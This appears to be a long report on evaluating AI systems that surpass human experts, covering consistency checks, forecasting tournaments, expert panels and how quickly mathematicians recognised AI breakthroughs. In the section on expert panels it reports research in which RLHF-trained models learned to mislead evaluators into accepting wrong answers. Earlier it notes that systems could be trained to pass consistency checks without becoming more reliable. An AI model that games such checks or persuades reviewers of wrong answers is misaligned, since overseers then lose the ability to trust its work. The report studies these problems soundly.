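In the same example, the method can recognise a much better system. The annotators agree on 68% of items, so the stricter limit on their average accuracy is 86%, and a perfect system would pass because it would match their majority vote 94% of the time. But if all five made the same mistakes on the same fifth of the questions, they would always agree, and the limit would be 100%. A perfect system would then match their vote only 80% of the time, so the method could not certify it. The same problem would arise with Manheim's doctors, none of whom can see the tumour.

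## What can be detected where answers cannot be checked?

No program can check a treatment plan or a legal judgment the way Lean checks a proof, and a military strategy can't be scored until somebody has tried it. Evaluators in these fields can look for contradictions in a system's answers, score its predictions once events have happened, or look for results that anyone can confirm by trying them. Otherwise they have to ask experts for ratings, which become unreliable as a system starts to pass the experts.

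### Looking for contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. An evaluator picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers fit that relation. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group, at least one forecast is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

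The researchers first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating, but Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions. A rating should also stay almost the same after Leela's own recommended move, but it changed by more than 0.5 in about 120 of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate, then lowered its estimate to zero after the move was played.

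Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. An algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table shows how often two OpenAI models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
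| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a running total never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Both ways of working out the chance of two events together agree (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the discrepancy there, so a gap of four percentage points counts as a serious failure. In the first row, the gap has to be more than 20 points.

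In the legal experiments, one model used the facts of a case to predict whether there had been a human rights violation. Rewording the fact that most influenced the model reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse criminal record.

A system can pass all such checks and still be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never breaks the first, second or fourth rule, and a chess program that calls every position a draw is consistent. Failing the checks doesn't show that a system is worse than experts either. Leela failed even though it is far stronger than any human player, and people contradict themselves too. Consistency checks can reveal errors, but they can't show that a system has surpassed the experts. Comparing error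 rates would at least require giving experts the same checks, and these experiments tested only machines.

Developers could also train a system to pass the known checks without making it more reliable. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, a difference of only about five questions.

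*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) applied the idea to newer models and measured inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, the trader can sell a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. More consistent models also tended to make forecasts that proved more accurate. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing models before the outcomes are known, as long as developers haven't trained them to pass the checks.

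### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts can be compared fairly only under a *proper* scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they really believe. A rule that awarded forecasters the probability they gave to what happened would not be proper. Someone who believed an event had an 80% chance would expect to average 0.68 by saying so, but 0.80 by claiming to be certain.

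The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes the site's proper scoring rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. To compare two forecasters, the rule subtracts one logarithm from the other and multiplies by 100. Suppose people give an event an 80% chance and a team of AI systems ("bots") gives it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.2), or about +41. If the true chance is 80%, the bots lose 2.6 points on average.

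Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the choice. In four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bot team lost to the professionals by 8.9 to 20.0 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team lost by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a loss of 20 points would mean the bots gave it 57%, and a loss of 0.26 would mean they gave it 69.8%.

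The summer result doesn't show which side was better. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies that the bots could really have been about six points ahead or behind. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who stood out for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the comparison gave a p-value of 0.41. This result doesn't show that the two are equally accurate, only that the test found no statistically significant difference between them.

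The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally do discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair, because superforecasters working under those conditions were below the expert frontier. It applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals' forecasts are current. However, Metaculus also combines the ten professionals' separate forecasts instead of asking them to work together.

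About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price reflects many people's judgement, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well someone would do by copying it. ForecastBench reports results on the *Brier Index*, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) explains. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

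Copying the market price would score 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A high score on these questions can therefore come more from the market price than from the system's own forecasting.

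Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, but weaker evidence that they beat them. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the open Metaculus Cup on 20 August, but that was an interim result, and with many entrants, the leader might have been lucky.

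Most of these questions have answers within months, but advice on law or strategy often depends on what would happen *if* someone acted, and nobody sees the result of the option not taken. Burden warns that a test can be sound in one setting and misleading in another. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought in November that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. That would be a good test of strategic reasoning within the game, though real wars and elections have causes that no game includes.

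Bail decisions have the same problem, because nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have returned to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). New York judges receive cases roughly at random, and some release more people than others. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and used an algorithm to choose which of them to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The people left free were less likely to miss court than those the stricter judges had released. This is evidence that the algorithm predicted better than the judges, but judges may also have aims besides ensuring that people return to court.

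### When the result is the proof

A report that a program is insecure can be checked once someone produces an input that makes the program crash or lets an outsider in. Anyone with a copy of the program can try the input in seconds, even if finding it took weeks and they don't understand how the AI system did it. Engineers may still disagree about whether a crash is dangerous. As with open mathematical problems, finding a flaw shows that a system has passed the experts only if those experts had seriously searched the same code.

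Experiments can also confirm a prediction nobody knows how to derive. In CASP, a competition held every two years, research groups predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other group. Many specialists in those groups used their own software, so this was a fair comparison with experts using their usual tools. But researchers informally treat a score of around 90 as competitive with laboratory measurement. Small differences above that level may reflect errors in the experiment, so this test also has a ceiling effect.

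A single successful experiment is weaker evidence when a system proposes many ideas. If 100 proposed drug targets are all useless, about five will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If a second laboratory repeats the test independently, an average of only 0.25 will pass both tests.

In medicine, researchers could randomly assign patients to follow either an AI system's treatment plan or their doctors' plan, then count the deaths in each group, without anyone having to judge which plan looked better. If the AI plan reduced deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But Manheim's worry about rejected prescriptions applies to trials too, because doctors and ethics committees would have to approve the treatments first.

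### What expert panels get wrong

Experts on a panel may mark down good work because they don't understand it. Chess gives an idea of how large this error could be. In Schut and colleagues' experiment, AlphaZero would have scored 25% on the first set of puzzles if its solutions had been marked by whether they matched those of the four grandmasters. Those puzzles illustrated ideas that people tend to miss, so the error would be much smaller in ordinary positions.

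In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned medical research proposals to expert reviewers, who gave lower scores to highly novel ones. Some novel proposals may have been worse, and people wrote all the proposals, so this is only indirect evidence about how panels would treat a superhuman system.

The evidence that panels reward persuasive mistakes is more direct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to produce answers people would approve of. The models became more convincing without getting better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming. The evaluators had a few minutes for each answer and were not leading experts, so specialists with more time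 would probably do better. But a specialist judging work above their own level has a similar disadvantage, and extra time may not make up for it.

Panels are more reliable when a system gives reasons they can check one at a time. The mathematicians who assessed the unit distance proof had not been able to find it themselves, but they could follow it. A doctor who sees only the verdict "cancer" for a scan that looks clear cannot check how the system reached it.

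### How much each method depends on human judgement

The table ranks the methods from least to most dependent on human judgement.

| Method | What people have to judge | Can it show that AI has passed the experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Test by effect | what counts as success | yes, if experts tried the same task |
| Scored predictions | which questions to ask, and unclear outcomes | yes, with enough questions and current human forecasts |
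| Consistency checks | which cases are equivalent | no, they only reveal errors |
| Comparison with annotators' combined labels | every item, plus whether their mistakes are shared | only that it beats the average annotator |
| Expert ratings | the quality of every answer | not reliably |

Consistency checks require almost no judgement in chess, because the rules determine whether two positions are equivalent. In medicine or law, someone has to judge whether two patients or two criminal records differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

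Using an AI system to mark answers doesn't necessarily reduce the dependence on people. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish between feedback based on observed results, such as whether a program runs, and scores from AI judges that learned their standards from people. An AI judge can mark far more answers than a human panel can, but it may have learned people's mistakes along with their standards.

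## How long do experts take to recognise that they have been passed?

Chess experts took between one and nine years to accept that programs had passed them, and Go professionals took nineteen months at most. Mathematicians probably took less than six months to accept that AI could solve major open problems they could not. These times are ranges because nobody observed when a system first had the ability, and experts changed their minds at different times.

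| Field | A system first had the ability | Public evidence appeared | Most experts accepted it | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | between 1997 and 2005 | 1997 to 2006 | around 2006 | one to nine years |
| Go | between October 2015 and March 2016 | March 2016 | between March 2016 and May 2017 | days to nineteen months |
| Major open problems in mathematics | between May and early September 2026 | May to October 2026 | October or November 2026 | five weeks to six months |

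The earlier date for mathematics applies if OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is enough to show that AI has passed the best human experts, and the later date applies if AI must succeed across many branches. The true lag may be longer in either case.

### Chess and Go

In 1968 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, lost a game of chess at a party to David Levy, the Scottish champion. McCarthy predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would. In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy recalls that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, but the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, about eleven years later than McCarthy had predicted.

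Experts remained divided for most of that time. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel that could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. In 1988 Garry Kasparov dismissed the idea that a program would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen before the end of 1988.

Newspapers around the world treated Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 as the moment when machines overtook people at chess, but the evidence became firm only around 2006. Much of the delay in recognising that experts had been passed was spent collecting that evidence, and an expert who accepted in 1997 that machines were better would have been guessing.

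People expected Go to take even longer. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take ten. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later.

Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He based this on AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui five months earlier, which were well below Lee's own standard. DeepMind had kept improving the program since then, so Lee was probably right about the older version but knew little about the one he would face. After losing the first game, he said he was very surprised.

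Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, announced that AlphaGo could not beat *him*. After AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee Sedol, Ke thought he would probably lose too, but he became more confident again when Lee won the fourth. Lee did not concede that AlphaGo was the better player even after losing the match 4–1. Five games left room for that doubt, but little of it remained after AlphaGo won 60 straight games online around the start of 2017 and beat Ke that May.

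### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, left an unusually clear record of how his opinion changed. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, AI could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. The system would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper (Besiroglu, 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*). Litt would be the judge. He staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the bet was worth taking for him only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of winning.

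That summer, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes Litt on whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon: "Obviously not." Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He also acknowledged that the remaining obstacles might fall soon, or might already have fallen, and an AI proof of the hypothesis came about sixteen months later.

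In February 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* judged that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". In it, Litt complained that parts of the internet had vastly overhyped every individual result. By the end of the month, he had written that he now expected to lose his bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). OpenAI announced the unit distance counterexample in May. The magazine's judgement may have been accurate for the systems mathematicians could use in February, but it was a poor prediction of the next three months.

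Litt conceded in early August, after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten long-standing problems. Nobody had met the terms of the bet, and the *Annals* had not accepted any paper written by AI. Tim Gowers had judged the unit distance proof good enough for the journal, but that problem is in geometry and combinatorics, not number theory. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explains that he had expected a system that could write one *Annals* paper to be able to write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. They still lacked many human skills but made up for this with other strengths, such as their enormous knowledge. Litt's concession therefore shows that he had changed his forecast, not that he thought AI had passed mathematicians in general.

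By that summer, experts could accept an individual result within hours. On Sunday 19 July, Levent Alpöge announced that an AI model had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when a polynomial transformation can be undone by another. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that mathematicians had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. By lunchtime his whole department was discussing it.

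OpenAI's 6 October release convinced many mathematicians that such results were no longer exceptions. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

The website behind Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) invited mathematicians to submit their first impressions. Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann theorem "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found nearly all the field's major open problems on the list and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later than it did. Roman Sauer discovered that a favourite technique of his had helped to solve two almost unrelated problems.

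These contributors chose to write in, so their messages can't be used to estimate what share of mathematicians agreed with them. Few of them disputed that AI could now solve problems that had defeated experts, but there is no similar agreement that AI is better at choosing problems or explaining the answers. Nicholas Williams, for example, wrote that the ability to solve problems no longer sets mathematicians apart, though he added that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

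### What developers knew first

Developers knew about the results of autumn 2026 before anyone else, usually by a few days or weeks. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows that several papers OpenAI released on 6 October are dated 23 September. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is for computers even to approximate the best solution to many problems. The table compares this 13-day gap with others from the same autumn.

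| Result | Earliest known private date | Public announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 5 September (end of the run) | 8 September | 3 days |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 23 September (date on the paper) | 6 October | 13 days |
| Quasi-Riemann theorem | 30 September (date on the paper) | 6 October | 6 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 16 November (end of Alpöge's timeline) | 20 November | 4 days |
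| Invariant subspace problem | 14 November (proof found) | 2 December | 18 days |

The gap is probably longer than the dates on OpenAI's papers suggest, because a paper may carry the date of its latest revision. At least one paper in the collection is dated 7 October, the day after the release.

Torres reports that Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. We can't tell from this what the constraint was or how much it delayed the announcement, but the publication date depended on more than when the mathematics was ready. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 in the week before the announcement, although Alpöge and Claude were about to finish one.

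OpenAI's model had the ability for longer than the dates on individual papers suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of an AI agent on the Navier–Stokes problem from 1 to 5 September, using an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than the newly released Astra. The same model seems to have produced the October results, because OpenAI linked to the Navier–Stokes announcement when it described the model behind them. If so, people inside OpenAI had access to this ability for at least five weeks before outsiders saw how far it extended. OpenAI had still not released the model when it published the October results.

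### Why experts were late

The best-supported explanation is that experts were judging older or weaker systems, and Lee's forecast is a clear example. In February 2026 Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that models had become useful research assistants, and that mathematicians who had tried only earlier ones didn't yet appreciate this. Wu had often asked ChatGPT about Thompson's group *F*, a famous object in group theory, without getting the answer that appeared in OpenAI's release. Wu guessed that the model was too old or had too little computing power. Unlike Lee, Wu could not have avoided the problem by being more careful, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the internal model.

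But access to the newest model would not have been enough to foresee everything. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who watched that attempt could easily have concluded that a proof was years away.

Experts can also underestimate a system by judging it on its typical output. During First Proof's opening round in February 2026, Lauren Williams said that a model produces a confident solution 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. Litt looked at some of the proofs circulating online and found most of them "largely bogus". Yet AI eventually appeared to have solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least partially. A mathematician who had read a few random submissions would have had a fair idea of how often the models were right, but would have badly underestimated what they could do when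 somebody found the correct attempt.

Some people also changed what they counted as impressive, though the evidence for this is thinner. After the October release, Wu noticed colleagues claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. This is one person's impression, and some of the colleagues may have been right. Raising the standard delays recognition only when people do it after a success. In February Carlo Pagano, who had used Google's Gemini on Erdős problems, called for tests on problems "of broader interest". He named that standard before AI met it, so it made later successes easier to recognise.

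Mathematicians do not seem to have resisted the evidence to protect their careers. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Its objection is to what OpenAI did, and it makes little sense unless the results matter. Noga Alon of Princeton had more to lose than most because he had solved dozens of Erdős problems. He still accepted the change, and according to Quanta Magazine he gave up working on the problems because AI had started to solve them.

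Career interests can also push people the other way. Mehtaab Sawhney, who predicted in February that AI would change mathematics, had taken leave from Columbia University to work for OpenAI, and Pagano was starting a joint position at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman praised the unit distance proof in May and announced in July that he was joining OpenAI. They may have joined because they were convinced, but a reader who discounts sceptics for having a stake in the outcome should discount these three too.

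The October results were often very hard to read, but this delayed understanding much more than acceptance. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. She found the paper that proved it impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "alien craziness". Aaronson was nevertheless "pretty sure" the next day that it was a proof, because Lean had checked it. He also noted that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone. In medicine or law, where no program can check an argument that people don't understand, one this strange might have gone unrecognised for years.

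### When people accepted AI too early

In October 2025 Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's collection of Erdős problems when he noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. ChatGPT found a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. It was an impressive literature search, but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post within days.

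Kevin Barreto made a similar mistake with Problem 333 that Christmas, and admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice". In both cases, people had a correct solution but were wrong about who had found it first. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a new solution to Problem 728 in early January, less than three months after Weil's post, so the claims were only slightly premature.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was premature by much longer. Hinton, whose research helped to create modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Five years later, AI was far from ready to take over the job, and hospitals were still hiring radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the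 analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing.

The continuing demand for radiologists refutes the advice to stop training them, but it doesn't directly measure whether they read scans better than programs do. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so a program could beat them at spotting tumours without replacing them. Programs' early successes came mostly on narrow tests, such as finding one kind of abnormality in a fixed set of images, and a program that passes such a test can do much worse on scans from another hospital. Following Hinton's advice would have left hospitals short of radiologists, and they could not have made up the shortage quickly because radiologists take many years to train.

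A checker shortens premature recognition as well as the recognition lag. One person who knew of the right 1977 paper could refute Barreto's claim the same day. Hinton's claim was harder to refute, because that would have meant comparing programs with radiologists on many kinds of scan and following up the patients.

### Did anyone notice sooner?

Some keen users recognised what AI could do several months before most professional mathematicians did. By December 2025 Barreto and Liam Price were convinced that the newest models might solve open Erdős problems. Until May, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results on Bloom's site, which surprised him because AI companies had also given the site attention. Wouter van Doorn took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because he suspected AI might soon be better at it than he was.

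These people used new models constantly, so they were less likely to base their judgments on old ones. But the same enthusiasm also led to Barreto's two false alarms, and we hear mostly about the enthusiasts who turned out to be right. To show that heavy users are better judges, somebody would have to record the opinions of many of them in advance, including those who expected breakthroughs that never came.

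People who build AI systems have a mixed record of predicting when they will pass experts. Besiroglu's prediction in March 2025 was closer than Litt's, but McCarthy's prediction about chess was too early and Coulom's about Go was too late. Bettors have a mixed record too. In October 2025, a prediction market on Litt's bet put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 63%, four months before Litt said he expected to lose, but forecasters were wrong by years about when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved.

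These reactions don't show whether younger mathematicians noticed sooner than older ones. Proofs and Prompts leaves out each contributor's career stage by design. Barreto and Price are in their early twenties, but Gowers, who won his Fields Medal in 1998, was among the first to say that an AI proof belonged in a leading journal.

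## What does the record imply for forecasts of AI capability?

AI passed the best mathematicians sooner than most forecasters expected, and some forecasters were wrong by decades. Earlier game programs had taken many years to go from beginner to champion level, which suggested that people would get plenty of warning.

### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research group, studied how long machines took to cross the range of human performance at several tasks. The Go figure below is from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and the figure for the video game StarCraft is from Korzekwa (2020).

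| Task | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | beginner to top level | about 21 years (1998–2018) |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The starting dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a graph that gives a 1957 program a beginner's rating of 800, and AI Impacts could not find the graph's sources. The date for Go is based on informed guesses by a programmer and a Go website.

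In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander writes that he once found it convincing that the range of human ability is narrow, so AI could pass ordinary people and geniuses in quick succession. He changed his mind because of the chess record.

How much warning people get depends on how far the best human is above professional level and how fast AI systems cross that range. By AI Impacts' figures, chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in 49 years, or 43 a year. Professional level (2,200) was about 650 points below the best human rating in 2006 (2,851), a gap that programs would take 15 years to cross at that average pace. If the gap had been only 40 points, people would have had less than a year's warning.

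There was much less warning in mathematics than in chess. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and AI reached gold a year later. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture followed ten months after that, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months after the counterexample. People usually need a decade or more to get from an olympiad medal to results like these, so the warning was short because the systems improved quickly, not because the human range in mathematics is narrow.

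Progress on open problems is also harder to see than progress in chess. A chess rating rises with each small improvement, but the number of problems a system has solved stays the same even if it can find nine-tenths of a proof. Tests on unpublished research problems, such as the one reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), make some of this progress visible.

### Olympiad forecasts and expert panels

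In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance that AI would reach the olympiad gold standard by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence about whose general view of AI is right. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one.

Yudkowsky specified that he meant technical ability, because an existing challenge also required developers to publish their program before the contest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't publish theirs in 2025, so the answer would have been no under that rule.

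The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters a similar question in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
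| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four results, however closely the results are linked. If the results were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000, but they aren't, because general progress in AI raises all the scores together.

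The participants weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

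In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

These figures reflect the rule for counting a solution as well as judgements about AI. A solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised it, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. A proof from late 2026 can't meet the rule before late 2028, so people who gave almost no chance for 2027 will score well, even though AI helped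 to solve two of the problems in 2026.

### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known forecast is the Metaculus question "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?", which either a proof or a disproof would settle. The median answer in 2021 was 2067, according to Metaculus' essay *Riemann Hypothesis*, published that year. It later moved to April 2044, with a one-in-four chance of an answer before 19 June 2030, according to a list beside another question, casens' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026. Days before the proof, it was 2035, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026).

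The 2021 essay made two estimates of its own from past experience. The first assumed that mathematicians' effort on the problem had grown by 2% a year, so that all past effort equalled about 50 years of work at the 2021 level. That suggests about a 1 in 50 chance of a solution each year and a median solution date of 2056.

The second estimate used the Millennium problems, which had produced one solution in 147 problem-years (seven problems over 21 years). Laplace's rule, a standard correction for small samples, adds one success and two trials. This gives a rate of 2/149, or 1.3% a year per problem, and a median solution date of 2073.

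Without any assumptions about AI, the two methods imply roughly a 10% and a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026. A forecast with a median decades away can still include a real chance of an early result, so the proof alone doesn't show that the 2021 forecasts were unreasonable.

The forecasts from autumn 2026 are harder to defend. By mid-October, AI had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and a proof of the quasi-Riemann theorem, but the median forecast was still about nine years away. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date. But Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters on the institute's panel also gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

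Claude did worse than either group. In a forecast reproduced by Mowshowitz, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the chance per day were constant, a median forecast date of 2035 would imply about a 0.9% chance within 40 days, nearly 18 times Claude's figure.

Some crowd forecasts came closer. In about November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38% probability on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). An older Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, stood at 58%.

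Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. On a real-money prediction market, the implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

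In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

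Todd checked numerical forecasts against benchmark scores and other published figures. Many came from the institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
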